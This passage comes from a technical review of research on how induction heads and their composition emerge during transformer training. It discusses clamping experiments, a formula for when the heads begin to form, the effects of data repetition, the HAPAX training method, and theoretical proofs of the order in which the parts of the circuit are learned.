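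In an attention layer, this dependence can be very direct. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified layer in *The emergence of sparse attention*. The layer must pick out one relevant token and convert it into the right output. Its output weights start at zero, so at first where it attends has no effect on the output, and attention receives no training signal. The output weights do receive a signal, but it is weak because the relevant token gets only a small share of the attention. Once these weights improve, attention starts to improve too, and each speeds up the other. This would help explain why copying matters so much for the timing of the induction circuit.

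The plateau doesn't require a large network with many other things to learn. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* restricted training to three parameters that together form an induction circuit, and the circuit emerged in much the same way but slightly sooner.

### Several heads feed several others

The product model represents each part of the circuit as a single component, but the trained transformer had several copies of each. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token. To find out which induction heads used them, the researchers removed all but one head from each layer but kept the second layer's value vectors from the intact model. One previous-token head supported three different induction heads. The strongest induction head could use any of the three previous-token heads, and the best pair reached 90% accuracy.

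The connections are therefore many-to-many, and an induction head can form without one particular head forming first. Composition scores, computed from the same model's weights, picked out the strongest connections but were otherwise much noisier than these tests.

The second layer was just as redundant. The strongest induction head solved 98% of sequences by itself, but removing it from the full model lowered accuracy by only one or two points because the other heads compensated. Removing any other single head had almost no effect.

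The researchers also trained the model with only one second-layer head active. Each of the eight heads could learn the task alone, but the phase change came later than in the full model. The strongest head in the full model also learned fastest alone, but the order of the others was less predictable. The second head to emerge in the full model was one of the slowest alone. When the strongest head trained with just one other, the pair learned almost as fast as all eight.

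Extra heads thus speed up learning without removing the phase change. This is compatible with the shifted-key experiments, in which an ordinary four-layer model learned no faster than a two-layer one. Once a model has a few suitable heads, adding more may make little difference.

The model also used V-composition, which the standard account of the induction circuit doesn't require. The researchers removed groups of first-layer heads, then restored either the second layer's attention patterns or its values.

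| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with attention restored | Accuracy with values restored |
|---|---|---|
| the three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| the other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads mainly determine where the induction heads attend, while the other first-layer heads mainly change what the induction heads copy. But in the two-layer language model that Elhage and colleagues studied, removing V-composition barely affected the loss. The small image model's induction circuit may therefore be more complicated than necessary, or the extra connections may make copying easier to learn.

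### More characters delay matching, more labels delay copying

The phase change comes later when the task has more characters or more labels. These two delays look alike in the ordinary loss curves. To separate them, the researchers supplied the first layer along with either matching or copying, and watched how quickly the model learned the remaining part.

More characters slowed matching but not copying, presumably because the model has to tell more images apart. More labels slowed copying but left matching as fast as before. When the researchers supplied only the first layer, both changes delayed learning, and the cause was again unclear. The pattern held for most of the five random starts, though in some ordinary runs the model learned 15 labels as quickly as 10.

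The paper suggests that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. A larger vocabulary could also make matching harder, since in ordinary text the same token can be A in one sequence and B in another. Zucchet and colleagues found a longer plateau with a larger vocabulary in a similar recall task, but their experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

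### A second layer borrowed from another strategy

A follow-up by many of the same researchers, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2025), comes close to the missing experiment, in which only the first layer has to learn. They trained a similar two-layer model on 12,800 characters. When the labels were random in every sequence, the model got stuck on a long plateau. But when they fixed the second layer and the unembedding at weights from another model, the rest of the network learned the task quickly.

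That other model had trained on data where each character always had the same label, so it could solve the task in more than one way. It used induction at first, then switched to retrieving the character's label from its weights and looking for that label in the context. During the switch, the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current token, while the second-layer heads barely changed.

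The borrowed second layer might have helped only because it had once been part of an induction circuit. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues took second layers from a model whose training data never allowed induction. A new first layer could still learn induction if the second layer came from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that run, but not if it came from earlier or later.

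One end of a connection can therefore form for a different purpose and then make the other end easy to learn. This makes it more plausible that the early composition Hoogland and colleagues saw in their language model first served some other purpose. It also means that two heads can compose to do something that doesn't require two layers. The memory-based strategy relied heavily on K- and V-composition, although a one-layer model could learn it too.

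### Is attention or copying the bottleneck?

Other training experiments suggest that attention causes most of the delay, even in models with nothing to compose. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a transformer with one layer and one head to add neighbouring numbers. Fixing the attention map at its final form removed the plateau, but fixing the MLP or the embeddings at their final values didn't. Multiplying the attention on the right positions by 10 made the model learn sooner, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made the model learn later.

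*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in a task where each output depends on only three of 16 input bits. Pushing every head toward the correct positions during training made the model learn smoothly and almost immediately. A plateau alone is therefore poor evidence of composition.

They also tested Pythia models, using saved checkpoints rather than intervening during training. They took the attention patterns of 16 influential heads from the first checkpoint that could continue a repeated sequence and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the ability. Only the attention had changed, so the earlier checkpoint must already have been able to copy much of what it attended to. Copying may therefore be less of an obstacle in these language models than in the image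 task, at least by that point in training.

But the patch provides little evidence about composition, because it gives the induction heads their final attention patterns directly, so those patterns no longer depend on a previous-token head.

Copying seems to matter for how induction heads develop in Pythia. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) searched for the training examples that strengthen these heads. A measure that included both where a head attends and what it writes was better at finding such examples than one based only on where it attends.

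### Matching doesn't belong to one set of weights

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* why the matching subcircuit should not be equated with the induction head's query and key weights. They froze all the query and key weights at their random starting values and trained the rest of the model. It still formed induction heads and reached 97% accuracy on a recall task, compared with 100% for an ordinary model. When they fixed the attention patterns themselves at random, accuracy fell to 11%.

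Freezing a head's query and key weights doesn't fix its attention pattern, because training can still change the vectors those weights act on. For example, if the induction head's QK circuit is frozen, training can still adjust the previous-token head's OV circuit, the embeddings and the MLP layers to suit it. Freezing weights therefore removes only one way of learning a computation, unlike clamping an activation, which supplies the computation's result.

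### From images to language

The image task mainly rewards the complete circuit, while ordinary text also rewards some of its parts, such as copying, which even one-layer language models learn. Under the product model, learning these parts early should shorten the plateau, but clamping a model on an artificial task can't show by how much. A short run on one task also can't show the later turnover that Xu found in models trained on trillions of tokens.

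Clamping also requires researchers to know the ideal behaviour in advance. It can test a proposed circuit, but it may miss functions that the proposal leaves out. In language models, an induction head would therefore be riskier to clamp than a previous-token head, because induction heads do more than the simple matching rule describes.

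## Changing the data and the batch: what sets the timing

Researchers can also change the training data or the number of tokens per weight update, without intervening on the network itself. This is less precise than clamping, because it shows when induction heads form but not which part of the circuit delays them. But it works on ordinary text and on fairly large models.

### A formula for when the heads begin to form

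Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings predict fairly well when induction heads begin to form. The number of training tokens at that point is about

$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Here $B$ is the batch size (the number of sequences in each update), $C$ is the context size (the number of tokens in each sequence), and $T = e^{13.26}$ is a constant of about 574,000.

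They fitted the formula to 35 models. Of these, 29 were GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million parameters, which they trained on web text with various batch and context sizes. The other six were public Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they approximated the curve of the highest prefix-matching score with three straight lines and took the first bend as the emergence point. The formula therefore predicts when the score starts to rise, not when the heads are fully formed.

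For a model with $B = 16$ and $C = 1{,}024$, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, since $16^{0.63} \approx 5.74$ and $1{,}024^{0.38} \approx 13.9$. At 16,384 tokens per update, this is about 2,800 updates.

Pythia uses much larger batches, with $B = 1{,}024$ and $C = 2{,}048$. The two factors become 78.8 and 18.1, and the prediction rises to about 0.8 billion tokens. But each update now covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the heads should begin to form near step 390. Pythia needs 18 times as many tokens as the smaller model but only a seventh as many updates.

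Dividing $N$ by the tokens in each update, $BC$, gives the number of updates:

$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

According to the fitted exponents, doubling the batch cuts the number of updates by 23% and raises the token count by 55%. This result falls between two extremes. If each extra sequence in a batch were as useful as a separate update, the number of updates would halve and the token count would stay the same. If extra sequences were useless, the number of updates would stay the same and the token count would double. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of which way to change the weights, but the model still takes only one step per batch.

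Doubling the context length cuts the number of updates needed for induction heads to form by 35% and raises the number of tokens needed by only 30%. Longer contexts probably help more because they also contain more repeated pairs of tokens, which an induction head can use.

Model size made no detectable difference (p = 0.97), though this may not hold for very small models. When *Mechanistic Data Attribution* retrained small Pythia models with frequent checkpoints, the main induction head formed later in the 14-million-parameter model than in the 160-million-parameter one.

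The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates how much the formula explains. The observed token count is the number of updates multiplied by $B$ and $C$, and the prediction also contains $B$ and $C$, so the two would correlate even if the formula predicted updates badly. In a harder test, predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation, which is still good for a formula with two inputs.

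### Where the formula becomes less accurate

Aoyama and colleagues trained six of their configurations with three random seeds each. The table compares the average results with the formula's predictions.

| Batch size | Context size | Updates predicted | Updates observed | Tokens observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
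| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

Adding more tokens per update helps less when the number is already large. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 cut the number of updates by only 16%, compared with an expected 40%, and increasing the context length from 1,024 to 2,048 cut it by 11%, compared with an expected 35%. Aoyama and colleagues compare this with the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches stop improving each update much.

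The exponents also depend on which models go into the fit. Fitting only these six configurations raises the batch exponent in the formula for updates from 0.37 to 0.47 and lowers the prediction for Pythia from 0.82 billion tokens to about 0.69 billion.

The small models of Olsson and colleagues were not part of the fit, so they offer a rough check on the formula. They were trained on about a million tokens per update, in contexts of 8,192 tokens, so their batch size was about 128. The formula gives about 0.4 billion tokens, but their phase change began at around 1 billion. Part of the gap may come from measuring different things, since Olsson and colleagues defined the phase change window by the in-context learning score. Their contexts were also four times longer than any in the fit.

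The learning rate may also affect the timing. Learning-rate warmup ended after about 10 million tokens in the GPT-2-style models, far sooner than in the models of Olsson and colleagues. The formula has no term for the learning rate, which was the same in all the GPT-2-style models.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, trained models with 162 million parameters and found that a higher learning rate made them copy sooner. Their result for batch size seems to contradict the formula, though. Copying appeared after about 38,000 updates at each of three batch sizes, so doubling the batch size doubled the tokens required.

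The two studies probably measure different stages of the same development. Lv and colleagues gave their models 50 random sequences, then a 12-token prompt from one of them, and required the exact continuation. Their model's in-context learning score had already levelled off by about step 4,000. Their test therefore measures when copying becomes reliable in a difficult setting, which is long after the first induction heads should have appeared.

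### How often a repeated token predicts what comes next

To separate the effects of repetition and context size, Aoyama and colleagues kept the context at 64 tokens and varied the share of training sequences that contained a repeated pair of tokens. With more repetition, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply, but the point in training when it began to rise didn't change significantly. When only 30% of the sequences contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

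The evidence on the starting point is weak. More repetition was associated with an earlier starting point (correlation −0.64, p = 0.12). These reported values imply that the calculation used only seven models, so even a fairly large effect could fail to reach significance.

A pair of tokens repeats when a token recurs and is followed by the same token as before. Aoyama and colleagues call the rate at which tokens recur *frequency*, and the probability that the same token follows when a token recurs *reliability*. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens have appeared before, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, A and E, are followed by the same token as last time, so the reliability is 0.5.

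They trained 60 models on artificial text with different combinations of the two. Each text started from the word-pair statistics of real web pages, and the experiment imposed the chosen frequency and reliability on its second half. Below a rough boundary, induction heads did not form:

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

The boundary is at a reliability of about 0.20 when the frequency is 0.5, and about 0.37 when the frequency is 0.1. It marks the middle of a smooth fitted curve rather than a strict cutoff, and heads did form below it, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3.

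Reliability matters more than frequency. A text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 has as many repeated pairs as one with these values reversed, but induction heads formed only in models trained on the first. This makes sense because a head that copies the old continuation would be wrong nine times out of ten on the second.

The boundary doesn't carry over to natural text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, 64-token sequences have an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of only 0.07. This is well below the boundary, yet models trained on those sequences did form induction heads, probably because the reliability of repetition varies from token to token in real text, whereas it was the same for every token in the artificial text. A surname may predict its continuation almost perfectly while "the" predicts very little, and a model can learn induction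 from the surnames.

Repetition alone wasn't enough, either. Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which each token was independent of the one before, then imposed a frequency and reliability of 0.9. No head developed a high prefix-matching score, although some raised the logit of the correct token. Aoyama and colleagues don't know why, but the result suggests that these models may have found a way to copy that the prefix-matching score doesn't detect.

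Close to the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when a few tokens were very common and most were rare, as in natural language, and when tokens also fell into categories whose members behaved alike.

### When longer sequences cause delay

The opposite effect of sequence length appears in the associative recall task of Zucchet and colleagues. Each sequence lists pairs of tokens, each made of a key and a value, then repeats one of the keys, and the model has to give its value. The length of the plateau follows

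$$T_{\text{plateau}} = 0.55\,N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\,N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the vocabulary size and $N_{\text{pairs}}$ is the number of pairs in the sequence. Doubling the number of pairs makes the plateau almost five times as long.

Their simplified one-layer model shows why longer sequences can delay learning. In a sequence of $n$ tokens, the relevant one starts with $1/n$ of the attention. If each token is a vector of $d$ numbers, the initial training signal is proportional to $1/(n\sqrt{d})$, and the plateau lasts for a time roughly proportional to $n\sqrt{d}$. If the relevant token appears $k$ times, it starts with $k/n$ of the attention and the plateau is about $k$ times shorter.

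In this simplified model, the exponent for sequence length is about 1. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that it is above 2 in the recall task because two attention layers have to learn to focus on the right tokens, and each adds to the exponent. If they are right, the need for composition makes the delay grow much faster with length. Both layers learned their patterns together in a single transition, but the experiment doesn't isolate each layer's contribution to the exponent.

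Longer contexts may help in language modelling because ordinary text gives the model a prediction to learn from at every token, and longer contexts contain more repeated pairs. In the recall task, each sequence has only one answer to learn from, however long it is, so extra pairs only add wrong places to look. Aoyama and colleagues think the benefits in ordinary text outweigh the extra difficulty until those benefits start to level off, though they treat this explanation as plausible rather than established. The weak gain between contexts of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens fits the explanation, and in some of their runs the heads appeared to form later at the largest context sizes.

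The two studies also seem to disagree about repetition. In the recall task, repeating the relevant key within a sequence made the ability emerge up to four times sooner, and using some keys more often across the dataset made it emerge up to twice as soon. But Zucchet and colleagues defined emergence as the point when accuracy reached 5%. A curve that starts rising at the same time but climbs more steeply also crosses that threshold sooner, so at least some of their speed-up could be the change in slope that Aoyama and colleagues saw.

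Too much repetition can lead a model to learn a shortcut. If the correct pair usually appears several times, the model can succeed by choosing the most common value in the sequence, without looking for the key. Some models trained on highly repetitive sequences learned this shortcut and did badly on sequences without repetition.

### Do particular examples trigger the change?

A sudden change in behaviour might have a sudden cause, such as an unusual run of training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* tested this by estimating how much each training sequence $z$ influenced an induction head:

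$$I(z) = -\nabla f^T H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here $f$ measures how strongly the head raises the logits of the tokens it should copy, $L(z)$ is the loss on the sequence, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. The result estimates how much $f$ would change if the sequence counted slightly more in training.

Retraining the models on altered data supported the estimates. In four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, removing roughly the top tenth of sequences by influence delayed or weakened induction heads, while duplicating those sequences made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random sequences had almost no effect. The altered runs eventually reached similar scores, so the influential sequences mainly affect how fast the heads form.

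Many of the influential sequences were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML, database records and strings of meaningless repeated characters. We would expect this from the results on frequency and reliability, because a repeated token in such text is usually followed by the same token as before.

These influential sequences were spread evenly over the training period studied, so their timing does not explain the sudden change. In an experiment on the 14-million-parameter model, influential sequences from earlier or later in training replaced those from steps 1,400–1,500. Sequences from every stage worked better than random ones.

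Induction also kept developing when the experiment randomly removed 95% of the sequences in the window from training. The timing formula makes this less surprising. Removing 95% of each batch reduces the effective batch size by a factor of 20, and the formula predicts that the model would then need only about three times as many updates.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* concludes that progress accumulates steadily until the model has seen a critical number of tokens. The even spread of influence supports steady accumulation, but the critical number can't be constant. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, it ranged from about 21 million tokens to hundreds of millions, depending on the batch and context sizes.

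The method covers only the induction head's own weights, so it would miss a sequence that helped composition by improving the previous-token head that the induction head reads from.

Changing the influential sequences also changed the models' in-context learning scores, which rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* presents this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. How well the result supports that claim depends on what the score measures.

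### Removing the reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this with a training method called HAPAX, named after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads normal text, but a token doesn't count toward the loss if it completes a pair that has already appeared in the context. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" appears twice, the second "Dursley" doesn't count.

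Two models with 1 billion parameters were trained on 41.7 billion tokens each, one normally and one with HAPAX, which omitted the loss on 31.7% of the tokens. HAPAX lowered accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens by 66% relative to the ordinary model. Training on fewer predictions didn't cause this drop. After 5,000 steps, a model trained without the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

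The usual phase change also disappeared. In the ordinary model, the prefix-matching scores of 12 of the 128 heads rose suddenly above 0.8. In the HAPAX model, only one head passed 0.8, and its score rose gradually over about 1,800 steps. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest scores, six made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model.

This result is predictable from the method. Wherever the loss still counts, the current pair of tokens is new to the text, so a head that copies the old continuation is always wrong. HAPAX therefore removes the reward for copying and also gives the model a reason to find the old continuation and suppress it. Finding it could require the same K-composition that an induction head uses. The experiment therefore suppresses copying without removing every reason for heads to compose.

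Şahin and colleagues give another reason why some prefix matching survives. They took the output of an early layer containing previous-token heads from the ordinary model at step 5,000 and inserted it into the same model at its random starting weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads with the highest scores after this change were among the top five at the end of normal training. Some heads seem to have an early advantage because their random starting weights happen to read previous-token information slightly better. This agrees with the clamping experiments, where a model's starting weights also seemed to influence which connections formed.

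### Learning from examples without the phase change

Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital after seeing five examples. In some tasks, the correct answer could still appear among the examples by chance, so they also ran a version that kept it out of the examples.

| Tasks | Ordinary, standard | HAPAX, standard | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
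|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| word forms and meanings | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| translation | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| sentence-level | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |

The HAPAX model did about as well overall as the other model in the standard version, and better when the examples excluded the answer. In that second version, both models acquired the ability at about the same point in training.

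A model that avoids repetition has an unfair advantage when the answer can't be in the examples, especially if there are only a few possible answers. A higher score on such a test is therefore not evidence that HAPAX makes a model better at learning from examples. In labelling sentences by sentiment, the HAPAX model scored 36.8% with the answer excluded from the examples, and the ordinary model scored 2.7%. In the standard version of the task, the ordinary model scored 64.6% and the HAPAX model 17.4%.

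The word-form and translation tasks are more informative because excluding the answer barely changed either model's score. The HAPAX model did better on both, although both models were poor at translation. So at least some learning from examples doesn't require the usual phase change.

A stricter form of HAPAX also ignored tokens that were only similar to an earlier continuation, which removed the loss on 52.5% of tokens. Its average score in the standard version fell to 10.9%. Some of these tasks might therefore benefit from the copying that ordinary HAPAX leaves intact, but the stricter form also removes a lot of useful training unrelated to copying.

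These results weaken the claim that the phase change underlies in-context learning in general. Olsson and colleagues based that claim largely on one score, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. When Şahin and colleagues calculated this score only where copying could predict neither token, the ordinary model's sudden improvement disappeared, and it no longer differed significantly from the HAPAX model. The score's jump during the phase change therefore mostly reflects copying. The link that *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found also mostly reflects copying, since it used a very similar score.

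The phase change still matters for in-context learning that involves copying, which includes a large share of the predictions in ordinary text. An ordinary model may also use its induction heads for tasks it could have learned another way. The HAPAX results come mainly from a single run of each model, but a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters and runs with two other seeds showed similar trends.

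Function-vector heads, which carry information about the task the examples demonstrate, still formed in the HAPAX model and contributed to its performance on these tasks. Earlier evidence suggested that some of these heads begin as induction heads and change roles later, but function-vector heads can evidently form without a preceding burst of strong induction heads.

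## What can be proved about how composition is learned

A proof can explain why the parts of an induction circuit form in a particular order, but only for a model simple enough that its gradients can be calculated exactly. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* does this for a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer. It derives the order while training the parts of the circuit together, whereas several other proofs train the layers one after another, which fixes the order in advance.

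### From thousands of weights to 19 numbers

Each training sequence contains $N$ item-label pairs, followed by a repeat of one of the items. The model must output that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors with $D$ entries, and every sequence uses new ones, so the model cannot solve the task by memorising pairs.

Each item also carries a random position vector, and its label carries the same vector with the two halves swapped. A head can find a label's item by applying $M$, the matrix that swaps the halves, to the label's position vector and matching the result against the items' position vectors. In this model, $M$ represents the relation "one position back".

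The heads have no value or output matrices, so they copy whatever they attend to without changing it. A single matrix replaces the query and key matrices. Each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, which gives every head its own dimensions to write to. A final linear layer reads the answer from the stream. The model has $28D^2$ weights, or 28,672 when $D$ is 32.

Symmetry removes nearly all of this freedom. Rotating all the items and labels in the same way turns each sequence into another that is equally likely, and the correct answer rotates too. The average gradient therefore can't favour one direction over another. Let $G$ be a block of that gradient for weights that compare one token vector with another. For every rotation or reflection $E$,

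$$E\,G\,E^T = G$$

An $E$ that flips the sign of one coordinate also flips the sign of every off-diagonal entry in that row and column, so those entries must be zero. An $E$ that swaps two coordinates also swaps their diagonal entries, so those entries must be equal. Only multiples of the identity matrix satisfy both conditions, so one number describes the whole block.

Blocks that compare tokens with positions must be zero, because flipping the sign of every token vector would flip the block's sign but leave the data equally likely. Blocks that compare positions with positions have two coefficients, one for the identity and one for $M$.

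All the weights start at zero, which fits this pattern, and every update preserves it. The weights can therefore be described by 3 numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer, whatever the values of $D$ and $N$. The proof assumes that each update averages over all possible sequences. Ordinary batches push the weights slightly off the pattern, but in the paper's experiments the weights still ended up close to it.

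Only three of the 19 numbers become large:

- $\alpha$ controls how strongly each label attends to its own item in the first layer.
- $\beta$ controls how strongly the second layer matches the query with the items that the first layer retrieved.
- $\gamma$ controls how strongly the output layer copies what the second layer retrieved.

Together they form an induction circuit, and $\beta$ is the K-composition between its two heads. The reduction to 19 numbers is a theorem, but only experiments support the claim that three are enough.

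### Why the output layer learns first

To follow the three numbers through training, the proof makes further assumptions. All the vectors are perpendicular and have length one, no position attends to itself, and the query always repeats the item from the *last* pair. Two attention weights then describe the model:

$$w = \frac{e^\alpha}{e^\alpha + 2N - 2}, \qquad a = \frac{e^{\beta w}}{e^{\beta w} + 2N - 1}$$

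Here $w$ is the last label's attention to its own item, and $a$ is the query's attention to the correct label. The loss is

$$L = 1 - 2\gamma a + \gamma^2\left(a^2 + \frac{(1-a)^2}{2N-1}\right)$$

When $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are all zero, attention is uniform, so $w = 1/(2N-1)$ and $a = 1/(2N)$. The gradient for $\beta$ contains $\gamma$ as a factor, and the gradient for $\alpha$ contains both $\beta$ and $\gamma$, so only $\gamma$ can change at the start.

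$\gamma$ grows because the average of everything in the context includes a little of the correct label, so outputting that average is slightly better than outputting nothing. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the loss falls from 1 to $1 - 1/(2N)$, a drop of about 3% for $N = 16$ pairs, and then plateaus.

Once the output layer copies what it receives, the second layer can reduce the loss by attending to the correct label. The first layer hasn't learned anything yet, but its uniform attention copies each item into its label with a small weight, $1/(2N-1)$. The second layer can learn to match the query against this copy, so $\beta$ starts to grow.

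Raising $\alpha$ strengthens the trace, but this helps only if the second layer reads it. Early in training, $\alpha$ grows at about $\beta$ times the rate of $\beta$, so it lags while $\beta$ is below 1. In the product model from the clamping experiments, all the factors start equal and grow together. Here, by contrast, each part supplies the training signal for the part before it, so the parts are learned in order, starting from the output.

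The second layer's task is easier than usual because the query always repeats the last item, so the last label is the only position that can contain any trace of that item. The formula for $a$ shows that a very large $\beta$ would solve the task even with $\alpha$ at zero, so sharp attention in the first layer speeds up learning but isn't necessary. In ordinary text, many later positions could hold traces of the same token, so the second layer would have more trouble learning before the first layer does.

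### Why the wait grows with the square of the context

The paper counts a number as having emerged when it first exceeds 1/2. The times for the three are

$$T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \qquad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2)$$

$\Theta$ means that the time grows in proportion to the expression in brackets, up to constant factors. At a fixed learning rate, time corresponds to the number of weight updates. Doubling the number of pairs therefore roughly quadruples the time the full circuit takes to form.

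The square comes from having two layers. The query initially gives the correct label only about $1/(2N)$ of its attention, which makes the signal for $\gamma$ proportional to $1/N$. The signal for $\beta$ also passes through the first layer's diluted attention, so it is proportional to $1/N^2$.

For large $N$, the equations become simple enough to estimate the constants too. The output layer takes about $0.7N$ units of time, $\beta$ takes about $0.96N^2$, and $\alpha$ takes about $1.7N^2$. With 16 pairs, these times are roughly 11, 250 and 440 units.

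By the paper's definition, in-context learning has emerged once $\alpha$ reaches 1/2, but this is a low threshold. With 32 pairs, the query then gives the correct label only 1.60% of its attention, up from 1.56% at the start, and the loss has hardly moved. After that, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ speed each other up. Under the same approximation, the loss collapses at about $2.5N^2$, so the quadratic law also holds for the time at which the model solves the task.

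Measured emergence times followed the predicted curves. But these experiments also trained only the three numbers, started them at zero and always queried the last pair, so they confirm the algebra without testing whether the assumptions fit a real transformer.

### Other accounts of the same circuit

*The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning in an in-context classification task* (Reddy, 2023) had already described an induction head with three numbers, which correspond one to one with $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Reddy's model sets the attention scores directly, so it assumes the circuit's form and describes how the numbers inside it change. It can't explain why a network with thousands of weights would end up with that form. The symmetry argument provides part of that explanation.

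*Birth of a Transformer* finds the same order in a different task. Its sequences imitate the letter-pair frequencies in Shakespeare, except that each of a few trigger letters is always followed by the same letter within a sequence, and that letter changes from one sequence to the next. The proof takes one gradient step on the second layer's output matrix, then one on its key matrix, then one on the first layer's key matrix. The proof fixes this order in advance, so it can't show that ordinary training would follow it.

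Freezing experiments in the same paper are better evidence for the order. Training the key matrices achieved nothing until the output matrix had learned, while the output matrix could learn from uniform attention. It was also easier to learn the second layer's keys with the first layer frozen than the first layer's keys with the second frozen. This model kept its value matrices at random values, so the second layer had to learn which directions the first layer wrote to. But both layers learned better when trained together than separately, so the order isn't strict.

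*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) studies the opposite order, training the first layer, then freezing it and training the second. Each training sequence comes from its own Markov chain, a process in which the current token sets the probabilities for the next. The paper proves that the first layer's gradient measures how much information each earlier token carries about the current one. More distant tokens influence the current token only through the one just before it, so the previous token gets the largest gradient and the head learns to attend to it.

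This is consistent with the other proofs. In the model that Nichani and colleagues analyse, the output layer is already correct and the second layer starts with a weak version of the correct match. The size of that match, $\beta_0$, multiplies the whole gradient for the first layer. If $\beta_0$ were zero, the first layer would learn nothing, just as $\alpha$ can't change until $\beta$ does.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, also use Markov chains, but analyse a linear model without softmax in which all the weights in a layer start equal. After one gradient step, the second layer already favours matching identical tokens, while the first layer mostly favours the current token over the previous one. The second step makes the previous token dominant in the first layer. They saw signs of the same order in real two-layer transformers,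 but describe that evidence as less clear.

Edelman and colleagues' transformers also went through a stage like the $\gamma$ plateau, in which they predicted whichever tokens were most common in the sequence. When the researchers changed the data so that these counts were useless, the models learned induction much faster, even when tested on the original data. This stage may therefore delay the induction circuit. In their linear model, learning to count tokens pushes the first layer to attend to the current token, but induction requires it to attend to the previous one. The model with $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ can't show this effect because it has no weight for attending to the current token.

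Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, extend the theory to tokens that depend on several earlier tokens. Their transformer has two attention layers and, between them, a feed-forward layer that selects which earlier tokens to compare. They train the feed-forward layer, then the first attention layer, then the second.

Chen and colleagues' proof also starts with much of the circuit in place. Each first-layer head must begin with a preference for a different distance back. This condition is far stronger than the slight break in symmetry between the heads that they describe. Rearranging the condition shows that, with three heads, each must start with at least 98.8% of its attention at its own distance. The proof therefore does little to explain how previous-token attention arises from random weights. They do report similar results in experiments that train all the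 layers at once.

| Work | Given in advance | Order of learning |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* | three trainable numbers, all starting at zero | output, second layer, first layer (derived) |
| Reddy | the form of the circuit | no order imposed |
| *Birth of a Transformer* | random embeddings and value matrices | output, second layer, first layer (imposed in the proof, supported by experiments) |
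| Nichani and colleagues | correct output layer, weak correct match in the second layer | first layer, second layer (imposed) |
| Edelman and colleagues | linear attention, equal starting weights | second layer, first layer (derived) |
| Chen and colleagues | nearly complete attention patterns in the first layer | feed-forward layer, first attention layer, second attention layer (imposed) |

Two proofs derive the order in which the attention layers are learned, and in both the second layer comes before the first. In the proofs that train the first layer before the second, the training procedure imposes that order, and some of what the second layer would otherwise have to learn is supplied beforehand.

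Nearly all of these models also avoid a central difficulty of composition, which is matching the directions one head writes to with those another head reads. Giving each head its own dimensions removes most of this difficulty, but the clamping experiments suggest that the difficulty matters in practice.

### Which pair of heads wins

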